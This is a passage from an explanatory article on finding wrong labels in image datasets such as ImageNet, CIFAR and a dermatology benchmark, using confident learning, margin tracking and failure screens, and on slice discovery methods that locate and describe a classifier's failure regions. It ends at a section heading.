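Of the 160 images recorded as foxes that have a likely label, 20 are probably something else. Applying that share, 12.5%, to all 200 images recorded as foxes gives an estimate of 25 wrong labels. The same calculation gives 25 for cats and 20 for dogs, so the estimate for the whole dataset is 70 wrong labels, or 7%. The method then flags the 70 images with the lowest margins. B would be among them only if fewer than 70 images had a margin below −0.02. Some versions skip the ranking and flag the 56 images whose recorded and likely labels differ, and B is never one of those.

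The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, annotators may confuse tigers with cheetahs more often than with CD players, but every tiger photograph is equally likely to be mislabelled. This is a simplification, since annotators probably make more mistakes on blurry or unusual photographs.

### Tracking the margin during training

Confident learning needs several extra training runs. Other methods use the history of a single run, because networks tend to learn the right labels first and memorise the wrong ones later. One signal is the loss, which is high when the network gives the recorded label a low probability. Li, Fan and colleagues measured how well the loss separated wrong from right among the same CIFAR-10N labels. Its AUROC was 0.980 after two passes through the training data and 0.757 after 40.

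The area under the margin, which Pleiss and colleagues proposed in 2020, averages the logit gap between the recorded label y and the best other class over all T passes:

AUM = (1/T) Σₜ (z_y⁽ᵗ⁾ − max_{k≠y} z_k⁽ᵗ⁾)

Suppose the gap for image C is −4, −3, −1 and 2 over four passes. By the last pass, the network has memorised the label "fox" and the gap looks normal, but the average of −1.5 is suspicious. To choose a cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues assigned some training images to an invented extra class, so that their labels were certainly wrong, and looked at those images' averages.

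Dataset maps, which Swayamdipta and colleagues also introduced in 2020, plot each training example by the average probability of its recorded label over the passes and by how much that probability varied. Examples with a low average and little variation are hard to learn and often mislabelled, while strong variation suggests an ambiguous example. Image E could end up beside C on such a map, because a fox that the network confuses with a house cat is also hard to learn.

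Zhang and colleagues count both methods among the best-performing, but note that they need a model trained for the task. Li, Fan and colleagues developed a test for auditors who have only the finished classifier and not its training history. It uses gradients, which describe how each weight would have to change to fit an image's label better. The test ignores the overall size of the change and compares its pattern across the weights with the average pattern for each class. If an image of a cat is labelled "dog", its pattern matches the average for dogs poorly. The test then swaps the label for the class with the most similar pattern and flags the image if the new label fits better.

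On the heavily mislabelled version of CIFAR-10N, this test found 72% of the wrong labels, even though the network had already memorised 99% of them, and 97% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. It took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, whereas the extra training needed for confident learning took about 23 minutes.

### What people confirmed in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) carried out an early large check of such flags in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They ran confident learning on ten widely used test sets, six of images, three of text and one of sound. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flags. For each item, the workers chose the recorded label, the label suggested by the method, both or neither. An item counted as an error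 if fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label.

| Image dataset | Flags checked | Errors confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |

On average across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the confirmed errors implied that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The text and sound datasets raise the share of flags confirmed, which averages 35% for the six image datasets alone.

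The base rate, meaning the proportion of labels in a dataset that are wrong, explains some of the variation. Suppose a method catches 80% of wrong labels and falsely flags 1% of right ones. In a dataset of 10,000 images with 4,000 wrong labels, it flags 3,200 wrong labels and 60 right ones, so 98% of its flags are correct. If only 50 labels are wrong, it flags 40 of them and about 100 right ones, so only 29% of its flags are correct. A low share of correct flags on a clean dataset such as MNIST therefore doesn't show that the method is poor. But the base rate can't explain why the share was twice as high on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, since confirmed errors made up almost 6% of both datasets.

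To see what confident learning had missed, experts reviewed about 1,900 ImageNet images, roughly half of them flagged. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Confident learning had flagged only 11% of the dataset, so at these rates the flagged images contained about a quarter of all errors.

This result depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the errors among unflagged images, the experts chose "both", meaning that the recorded label was correct but another object was also present. Without these cases, 28% of flagged labels and 7% of unflagged ones were wrong, and the flagged images contained about a third of the errors. The error rate for the whole dataset is then about 9%, closer to the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found when they relabelled it.

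Some false flags were correctly labelled images of familiar objects from an unusual view, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine or a runway seen from inside an aeroplane.

The human verdicts can also be wrong. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked two groups of difficult ImageNet photographs. They saw the proposed labels in random order and were not told where each came from. The earlier corrections by trained annotators were completely incorrect on 50.6% of the 1,894 images in one group and 8.7% of the 1,078 in the other.

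### Results on ordinary photographs

Newer classifiers do much better on everyday photographs when many labels are wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues ran confident learning with a vision transformer, retraining all of its layers, and checked the flags against labels they treated as correct. The second-to-last column in the table, the share of wrong labels found, can be calculated from the other figures by multiplying the share flagged by the precision and dividing by the share of labels that are wrong.

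| Labels | Wrong | Flagged | Flags that were right | Wrong labels found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one annotator per image | 5.2% | 4.1% | 83% | 66% | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10N, several annotators combined | 8.3% | 5.8% | 92% | 64% | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst annotations | 39.4% | 34.3% | 93% | 81% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 34.7% | 84% | 70% | 0.925 |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 19.8% | 46% | 48% | 0.891 |

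The Food-101N images came from web searches for 101 dishes, and each image's label is the search term used to find it. More than half of the flags on this dataset were false alarms, although the AUROC was 0.891. The gradient test flagged fewer images, but 74% of its flags were correct.

The labels treated as correct in these tests also contain errors. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the images, and the researchers counted every flag as a false alarm. But Northcutt and colleagues had used crowd workers to confirm wrong labels on almost 6% of the CIFAR-100 test set, so some of these false alarms were probably real errors.

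### Random and systematic mistakes

Confident learning works best when labelling mistakes are random. Li, Fan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by deliberately mislabelling images. When they replaced 60% of the labels at random, the AUROC for detecting wrong labels was 0.967. When they changed 40% of the labels to a fixed similar class, such as from one kind of tree to another, it fell to 0.691, although fewer labels were wrong. In the second test, only 56% of the flagged images were mislabelled, compared with 40% of all images.

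A simplified example shows why. Suppose 40% of the maples in a dataset have the label "oak". A calibrated classifier trained on these labels gives a new maple a probability of 0.6 for maple and 0.4 for oak. The margin is then −0.2 for a maple labelled "oak" and 0.2 for one labelled "maple", and ordinary differences between photographs can easily give the correctly labelled maple the lower margin. If the wrong labels were instead spread evenly over the other 99 classes, each of those classes would get a probability of only about 0.004. The margins would be about −0.6 and 0.6, which are much easier to tell apart.

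*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports the same effect with real mistakes in the labels of document pages. Reviewers changed the label of 3,878 pages from "letter" to something else, and 3,253 of those pages were memos. In the test set, almost 31% of the "letter" labels were wrong, and confident learning found only 12% of these errors. Over all categories, 40% to 57% of its flags were correct, depending on the model, compared with a base rate of 11.8%. The most accurate of the eleven models had the highest share of correct flags but found the fewest wrong labels, perhaps because it had learned the annotators' habits best.

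On these pages, confident learning's thresholds did more harm than good. Flagging every page whose prediction differs from its label found 24% to 38% of the wrong labels, compared with 11% to 23% for confident learning, and the simpler rule's flags were right almost as often. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also reports that confident learning raises few false alarms but misses many errors, particularly when wrong labels have made the classifier worse.

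### Skin photographs: a much harder case

The weakest results come from CleanPatrick, the benchmark of skin photographs by Gröger and colleagues. Its images come from Fitzpatrick17k, which has 114 diagnoses taken from the captions of two online atlases. The researchers collected 496,377 yes-or-no judgements from 933 medical crowd workers and used a statistical model to combine them, giving more weight to reliable workers. By this measure, 32% of the labels were wrong.

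Confident learning ranked these errors with an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and SelfClean reached 0.58. No method's first 100 picks were clearly better than random ones.

Several differences from the photograph tests may explain this. The classes are finer and smaller, averaging 145 images per diagnosis, compared with 5,000 per class in the CIFAR-10 training set. The class probabilities also came from a simple classifier using fixed features from a small network trained on ImageNet, whereas Li, Fan and colleagues retrained the whole network. Gröger and colleagues report that other classifiers made no significant difference, but no classifier can recover details that the features leave out.

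Near-duplicate images could be another cause. They make up 21% of the collection, and two photographs of the same patient may well share a wrong diagnosis. If one is used for training and the other is scored, the classifier may reproduce the wrong label. Such pairs can also cause errors in SelfClean's results.

It is also unclear how many of the 32% are real errors. Three dermatologists judged a sample of 400 images, and their agreement on label errors was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority of them called 33 labels (8%) clearly wrong, although the sample covered the full range of the crowd's verdicts, from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong. The dermatologists and the crowd agreed on 67% of the sample.

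Doubtful verdicts limit the AUROC that any method can reach. Suppose only a quarter of the labels counted as errors are really wrong. If a score ranks all of these first and orders everything else at random, its AUROC is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63. But the methods still did poorly when judged by the experts' verdicts instead, with AUROCs of 0.56 for SelfClean and 0.55 for confident learning on the 400 images. Because there were only 33 errors, the true values could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.67.

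The definition of an error was narrow too. People were asked whether the label was "clearly wrong" and told to answer no if the diagnosis was probably wrong but possible under special circumstances. Flagging a probably wrong diagnosis therefore counts as a false alarm, even if a reviewer would have wanted to see the image.

In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) tested how much the comparison depends on forcing each image into one of two groups. They counted an image with a 60% chance of being clearly mislabelled as 0.6 of an error and 0.4 of a sound label. SelfClean still ranked first at detecting label errors, but BHN, which relies on a small set of verified labels, fell from second place to near the bottom.

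Gröger and colleagues also tried SelfClean on CIFAR-10N, where it reached an AUROC of only 0.61. This result may not be comparable with the 0.989 for confident learning on labels with about the same error rate, because Gröger and colleagues describe the original CIFAR-10 labels as the noisy ones, while Li, Fan and colleagues treat them as correct. If the methods were scoring the original labels, many of the "errors" they had to find were mistakes by the new annotators on images whose original label was right.

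### Off-topic images and near-duplicates

People agree more easily on which images don't belong in a collection. The experts and the crowd gave the same verdict on 96% of the sampled images. The crowd identified 613 off-topic images, including diagrams, laboratory equipment and photographs too blurred to show a skin condition. The table shows how many of these a reviewer would find with each of three review budgets.

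| Ranking | AUROC | First 100 | First 500 | First 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 | 4 | 18 | 37 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 0.636 | 25 | 75 | 99 |
| SelfClean | 0.669 | 52 | 105 | 131 |
| Isolation forest | 0.773 | 39 | 113 | 181 |

An isolation forest repeatedly divides the images at a random value of a random feature. Unusual images end up alone after fewer divisions, so the number of divisions is used as the outlier score. SelfClean, which uses clustering for this task, found more off-topic images in the first 100, although the uncertainty ranges overlap (42 to 62 for SelfClean and 30 to 49 for the isolation forest). In the first 1,000, the isolation forest found 50 more than SelfClean. All of these rankings found far more off-topic images than random picks did, but even the best one missed 432 of the 613 in its first 1,000.

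The same methods worked much better for near-duplicates. SelfClean ranks pairs of images by the distance between their feature vectors. It had an AUROC of 0.92, and its first 1,000 pairs were all real near-duplicates. Two older methods that compare pixels were no better than guessing. Perceptual hashing reduces each image to a short code based on its coarse pattern of light and dark, and the other method compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. Both struggle when the same skin condition is photographed from a different angle.

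This comparison may favour SelfClean, because Gröger and colleagues used a similar kind of feature vector to choose which pairs to show the crowd. They therefore had experts check 450 other pairs that the two pixel methods and a network trained on ImageNet labels ranked as most similar. None of the 300 pairs from the pixel methods were near-duplicates, but 26 of the 150 from the network were. The original search had missed some near-duplicates, but adding the new pairs hardly changed SelfClean's AUROC.

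An auditor can also use these flags to improve confident learning by keeping each group of duplicates in the same part of the data, so that a wrong label on one copy doesn't influence the prediction for another.

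## Is a confidently misclassified image hard, or is its label wrong?

Image C, the cat labelled "fox", and image E, the fox that the classifier takes for a cat, get the same value on every score. To tell such cases apart, a reviewer could run more classifiers. Guo used ImageNet's relabelled validation set to test whether images that dozens of different networks get wrong are hard, and found that most of them have a wrong label.

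### Images that every network gets wrong

Guo ran 103 public classifiers. The main analysis uses 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels and treats ReImageNet, the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, as the truth. A label counts as wrong if the annotators did not mark an object of that class in the image.

All 66 networks missed the original label on 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. The annotators were sure about 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed objects from several classes, so a network could be marked wrong for naming something that was there. Only 11% were what most people would mean by a hard image, a correctly labelled picture of a single class that none of the networks recognised. For 71% of the 1,833 images, at least one network named a class that was present.

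When retested on eight new random crops of each surviving image, the networks predicted the original label only 0.7% of the time. Hard images and wrong labels both produce this kind of persistent failure.

### A precise list that misses most wrong labels

Guo calls such a filter a failure screen, because it keeps only the images that a chosen set of classifiers gets wrong. The share of wrong labels among the images it keeps is

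θ = πc / f

where π is the base rate of wrong labels, c is the share of all wrongly labelled images that the screen keeps, and f is the share of all images that it keeps. Out of N images, Nπ have a wrong label and the screen keeps Nπc of them. It keeps Nf images in total, and dividing the first number by the second gives the formula.

For the strictest screen, c = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 0.21. Three in five images on the list are mislabelled, but the list contains only about a fifth of the dataset's wrong labels. The same calculation for looser screens gives the last column of this table.

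| Which networks must be wrong | Images kept | Kept images with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 27.6% | 58% |
| At least 40 of the 66 | 14.6% | 38% | 50% |
| At least 50 of the 66 | 11.5% | 42% | 43% |
| All 66 | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

Each time a stricter screen halved the number of images kept for review, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Because that share less than doubled, each halving lost about 30% of the wrong labels on the list. A strict screen suits an auditor who can review only a few images, while a loose one is better for cleaning the dataset.

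The formula also applies to the mistakes of a single classifier, where f is its apparent error rate. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the mistakes made by AlexNet, the least accurate of the 66 networks, and 42% of those made by the most accurate. A better classifier makes fewer real errors, so wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 networks gave to the recorded label. In a list of the lowest-ranked images, equal in length to the strictest screen's list, 58% of the images had a wrong label and 77% were on both lists. Counting failures therefore finds label errors about as well as averaging probabilities.

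### Where the pattern changes

The share of wrong labels depends on more than how few images pass the screen. ImageNet-A is a test set of web photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all misclassified by ResNet-50 networks. Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's selection rule to the 10,000 ImageNet validation images from those classes. An image passed only if a ResNet-50 misclassified ten crops of it and gave the labelled class a low probability each time. Only 2.3% of the images passed. A curve fitted to the other screens predicted that 60% of these would have wrong labels, but 24% did.

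When the network could choose among all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images survived and 28% of those had wrong labels. Limiting it to 200 classes prevents confusions with the other 800, and these confusions seem to be about as common for correctly labelled images as for mislabelled ones. The limit therefore removed two thirds of the surviving images without increasing the share with wrong labels. For ImageNet-A, people also selected clear pictures. One annotator judged 10% of 140 labels sampled from the published set to be wrong, about the same rate as in ImageNet.

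In CIFAR-10, by contrast, the flagged images were mislabelled more often than the curve predicts. Only 0.8% of its test labels differ from the most common human answer, yet about half of the images flagged by the strictest screens were mislabelled. The classifiers in those screens rarely misclassified a correctly labelled image, so few of the flagged images were genuine classifier errors. Each screen flagged only 13 to 36 images, so the percentages of mislabelled images are rough. An auditor of another dataset should check a sample of the flagged images instead of assuming that 61% are mislabelled.

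### What corrected labels do to accuracy

ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops. About half come from ImageNet, and Guo found that for 32% of these, every answer the benchmark accepts is wrong.

On the 4,767 images in this half that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that annotators found raised the best model's accuracy by only about one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the uncertainty range includes zero. The corrected labels made 26% of the model's former errors correct, but they also made 13% of its former successes wrong, because on those images it had matched a wrong label. A more lenient scoring that accepts both the new classes and the old label raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but it still rewards a model for repeating a wrong label.

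Some misclassified images are hard rather than mislabelled. Of the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong, 444 show only the class in their label, according to both relabellings. Guo tested 36 classifiers that were not used to select these images. Their average accuracy was 44% on the 444 confirmed images, 22% on all 5,735, and 79% on the whole validation set.

### How people relabelled ImageNet

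The builders of ImageNet searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked people whether the class was present. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes how a picture of a feather boa can be mislabelled "quill" if nobody offers "feather boa" as an alternative. Each image also got only one label, even if it showed several objects, and a few classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

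Their relabelling, ReaL, offered people several candidate classes at once, made up of the original label and classes proposed by six models. For about half of the images, all the models agreed with the original label, so the researchers kept it without a human check. For the rest, five crowd workers judged whether each candidate was present, and a statistical model combined their answers. This left 3,163 images with no accepted class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a similar project on 10,000 images, in which annotators chose a label for each distinct object.

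These projects concentrated on the validation set. For the much larger training set, ReaL relied on a model alone. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the model's predictions matched about 90% of the training labels. The other 10% could be wrong labels or model errors.

For ReImageNet, published in August 2026, Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, none of them an expert in fine-grained subjects such as wildlife species. The annotators worked through 97 groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, they looked through its images and wrote a working definition of each class. They then drew a box around each object, and could consult suggestions from two models. The researchers regularly gave several people the same images to compare their work. The annotators are still rechecking their labels in a second pass, comparing them with suggestions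 from newer models.

Many class definitions fit the images poorly. The class "tiger cat" contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Other classes overlap, since every agaric is a mushroom and every space bar is part of a keyboard. When a name didn't fit, the team preferred to revise it and keep the images.

### Images with several valid labels

The number of valid labels depends on how closely people look. ReImageNet found more than one class in 33.3% of images, compared with 14.9% for ReaL. At first, the ReImageNet annotators had to mark every object, including some only a few dozen pixels wide. The results depended on how hard each person searched, so the team told them to mark only objects that stand out at first glance.

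A classifier can look worse than it is when an image has several valid labels but only one counts as correct. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) compared 315 models on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built in the same way. Accuracy was about 6 to 14 points lower on the newer set. When any valid label counted as correct, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was below one point.

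They attribute much of the original gap to images with several valid labels, which make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 and 16% of ImageNet. But these shares come from two separate relabelling projects, and the ImageNetV2 project may have searched more thoroughly for valid labels. An earlier expert panel examined 1,000 images from each set and put the shares at 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for ImageNet. The difference between the two sets may therefore be much smaller than the first pair of figures suggests.

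### Why two careful relabellings disagree

Guo's counts for the 48,912 images with a clear annotation show where ReaL and ReImageNet differ on whether the original label is right.

| | Right according to ReaL | Wrong according to ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong according to ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

Their 86% agreement overstates how well they agree on which labels to reject, because most labels are right. Two relabellings that rejected the same numbers of labels at random would agree on 77% of images. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one project rejected, both rejected only 3,008, or 31%.

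ReaL rejected more labels than ReImageNet, partly because of its rules. Its workers could accept a class only if they were 95% sure it was present, and an image with no accepted class counts as mislabelled. ReImageNet's annotators marked any noticeable object, so they were more likely to find the original class in the image.

ReaL was more lenient in other ways. It kept the original label unchecked when all the models agreed with it, although models trained on ImageNet may have learned the same mistakes. For animals, it also counted the original label as a sixth vote, which could preserve errors that crowd workers can't see. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a very similar snake. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

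Some disagreements are about what a class means. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* gives the example of the class "black-footed ferret", which is the name of an endangered wild species. Almost all the pictures in the class show domestic ferrets. Nearly every label is therefore wrong by the dictionary definition, but most would be correct if the class were renamed "domestic ferret".

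In other cases, the picture doesn't contain enough information. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of people with white cream on their skin. The cream is probably body paint in the photograph at a festival and sunscreen in the one on a beach, but only the backgrounds suggest which.

### Checking the label first

An auditor should therefore check the label before calling an error a model failure. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network made on 20,000 ImageNet images. The scoring already accepted several labels per image, but five reviewers still found that 298 of the mistakes, or 44%, were correct predictions, unclear cases or images with a faulty label. The other 378 were real errors, and 41% of those would be obvious to anyone who knew the classes.

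The reviewers saw the image, the prediction, its probability and the accepted labels. They also looked at other images of the class to see what it covered in practice. Each reviewer judged the 221 predictions that no earlier panel had reviewed, and they discussed every case they disagreed on. Sometimes one person had noticed evidence that changed the verdict. In one picture, the network had predicted "taxi" for a yellow car that had no other sign of being a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same car model and style of number plate, which confirmed the prediction.

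A wrong label doesn't prove that the prediction is right, so a reviewer has to check both, which leads to four outcomes. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on 2,763 images that each show one class, but not the one in the original label. The models predicted the correct class for only 36% to 46% of these images. Some of the other predictions matched the old label, so they would never appear on a list of conflicts, and the rest named a different wrong class.

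| | Predicted class is present | Predicted class is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded class is present | Both are valid, so count no error | Keep the label and count a model error (image E) |
| Recorded class is absent | Correct the label and count no error (image C) | Correct the label or remove the image; the prediction is also wrong |

These decisions can change an error rate considerably. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the label on 30 of 100 photographs labelled as foxes. If reviewers find that 12 of the 30 show cats, as the classifier predicted, and the other 70 labels and predictions are correct, there are 88 foxes and 18 model errors, so the error rate on foxes is about 20% instead of 30%.

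## How do scattered errors become a described failure region?

In the last example, 88 foxes remain after reviewers correct the labels, and the model misclassifies 18 of them. Suppose 12 of those 18 errors show foxes indoors. Whether the classifier has trouble with indoor foxes depends on how many of the 88 are indoors. If 60 are, the error rate is 20% indoors (12 of 60) and 21% elsewhere (6 of 28), so the setting makes little difference. If only 15 are, the error rate is 80% indoors (12 of 15) and 8% elsewhere (6 of 73). An auditor therefore needs to count the correct predictions as well as the errors.

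A set of images R in a dataset D is a failure region if it meets two conditions. The first is that its error rate exceeds the average by a set amount τ:

error rate(R) − error rate(D) > τ

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) states this in terms of accuracy and sets τ to 20 percentage points. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares the region with the images outside it and requires a gap of 10 points. The right τ depends on the classifier. If the average error rate is 7%, a region with a 20% error rate has almost three times the average but is only 13 points above it, so it doesn't meet a 20-point threshold.

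The second condition is that the images share something a person can name, such as "foxes indoors". Without it, the first condition is trivial to meet. As Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, an auditor could put all the misclassified images in one set and get a 100% error rate without learning anything new.

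### Clustering images together with their errors

Slice discovery is the automatic search for failure regions, and most methods do it by clustering. Clustering by appearance alone can split a failure region or mix it with images the classifier gets right. Domino therefore clusters each image's feature vector v together with its recorded label y and its predicted class ŷ. It takes the vectors from CLIP, the network that represents pictures and text in the same space. Domino assumes that every image comes from one of several clusters, and the likelihood of an image is

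Σⱼ πⱼ · N(v | μⱼ, Sⱼ) · [P(y | j) · P(ŷ | j)]^γ

Here πⱼ is the share of images in cluster j, and N is a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and covariance Sⱼ. P(y | j) is the share of the cluster's images with label y, and P(ŷ | j) is the share with prediction ŷ. An algorithm adjusts these numbers to make the dataset as probable as possible.

The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions affect which cluster an image joins. Suppose two clusters contain only foxes, and the classifier predicts cat for 80% of the first cluster and 20% of the second. For another fox misclassified as a cat, the predictions favour the first cluster by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4 if γ is 1. If γ is 10, the default setting, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The fox can then join the first cluster even if it looks more like the images in the second.

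*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the audited classifier's own feature vectors. For the images of one class, it reduces each vector to two numbers, adds the classifier's probability for the recorded class as a third, and clusters the images by all three. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 20 images that are all misclassified scores 1 × 20 = 20, while a cluster of 200 with 80 errors scores 0.4 × 80 = 32 and ranks higher.

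### Searching for a compact set of errors

In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) search directly for a set of images that is coherent and has many errors. They link each image to its k nearest neighbours and define a set's compactness as the average number of those neighbours that are also in the set. The whole dataset would reach the maximum, k, so they compare only sets of equal size.

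Their method, MCSD, gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the classifier's loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to at most a fixed share of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights form the set. If λ is 0, the method picks the images with the highest loss, whatever they show. A larger λ favours images that are neighbours of one another. To find more regions, an auditor removes the first set and runs the search again.

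### How often the methods find a known region

Researchers usually test these methods by giving a classifier a failure region on purpose. Plumb and colleagues mislabelled every training image in a region, such as all pictures with both a square and a circle. They counted a region as found if clusters lying mostly inside it together covered most of it. "Most" meant at least 80% for simple drawings and at least 50% for photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

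Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The failure regions came from a rare subclass, a misleading cue that usually accompanies a class, or wrong training labels. Precision at 10 is the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the known region. The first two columns of the table show results from Plumb and colleagues. The other three show results from Yu and colleagues, who used the Eyuboglu benchmark. Spotlight is an older method that looks for dense areas with high loss.

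| Method | Regions found, drawings | Regions found, photographs | Precision at 10, rare subclass | Precision at 10, misleading cue | Precision at 10, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 29% | 32% | 43% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 53% | 36% | 52% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 18% | 26% | 29% |
| MCSD | not tested | not tested | 61% | 47% | 61% |

PlaneSpot beat Domino in the first two tests and lost to it in the other three. One reason may be the feature vectors. On photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the trained classifier's own vectors gave a precision almost 15 points lower than CLIP's. The gap was much smaller for misleading cues, probably because a classifier that relies on a cue also represents it. The classifier also got nearly every image in the drawings' regions wrong, which may have made those regions easier to separate in its own vectors.

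Every method that Plumb and colleagues tested found a smaller share of a classifier's failure regions when it had two or three instead of one. The methods often merged several regions into one cluster, and most also did worse on narrowly defined regions. A real classifier may have many small failure regions, so an auditor should expect to miss some. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their tool could give people a false sense of security for this reason.

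### Putting a cluster into words

Domino describes each cluster of images with a phrase chosen from thousands of candidates. It averages the cluster's CLIP vectors, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text vector has the largest dot product with the difference. For a cluster of indoor foxes, the subtraction removes most of what all foxes share, so the chosen phrase may be "sofa" instead of "fox". On photographs, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases and in the top ten in 49% to 57%, depending on the cause of the failure.

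Newer tools ask a language model to write the description. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images from each cluster and asked for five words describing what the images have in common. On photographs of dogs, the method identified visual disturbances that the researchers had added. On military vehicles, different clusters got overlapping descriptions. The researchers conclude that the method could speed up an audit but can't yet replace human review.

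These descriptions come from what the images look like, which may not be what caused the errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then calculates the class from them. This allows the researchers to change one concept and see how the prediction responds. The method works in three steps:

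1. For the misclassified images of each class, find the concepts whose change would alter the predicted class most.
2. Cluster the misclassified images by the model's logits for those concepts.
3. Describe each cluster by the concepts whose change would do most to move its images to another cluster.

In a bird dataset, one cluster contained land birds that the model had classified as water birds. The model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for them, and about 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized were water birds. The background alone didn't explain these errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed on water.

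On four datasets with known failure regions, each with two ways of training the model, CB-SLICE's precision at 10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. But CB-SLICE had an advantage because the annotated concepts included the causes of the known failures, such as the background behind a bird. Konforti and colleagues judged the newly discovered regions only by looking at examples. To use the method on an ordinary classifier, an auditor would have to train a concept model, which could make different mistakes from the classifier.

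For medical images, the words that describe a failure region can come from written reports. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) applied Domino's clustering to chest X-rays together with their radiology reports and metadata, such as the direction of the X-ray beam. To describe a cluster, they looked for words more common in its reports than in those of correctly classified patients with the same label.

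They created three kinds of failure. In the first, tubes and other devices appeared mostly in training images of patients without a collapsed lung, so the classifier could learn to treat a device as a sign of a healthy lung. In the second, the training data included few side-view X-rays of enlarged hearts. In the third, 30% of the positive labels for frontal X-rays were wrong. The table shows precision at 10, except in the first row, which gives the share of all misclassified images that have the relevant attribute.

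| Information used | Misleading devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without clustering | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |

Metadata worked best for the rare side view because it records the view. With wrong labels, more than half of the metadata runs produced no usable cluster. The gains over the first row are probably overstated, because the researchers reported the best of up to five clusters in each run, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't pick the best one.

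The most distinctive words were "tube" and "line" for the first failure, "lateral" for the second and "portable" for the third. "Portable" is an indirect clue to frontal X-rays, because a reader has to know how hospitals use portable machines to make the connection.

### Why the worst cluster looks worse than it is

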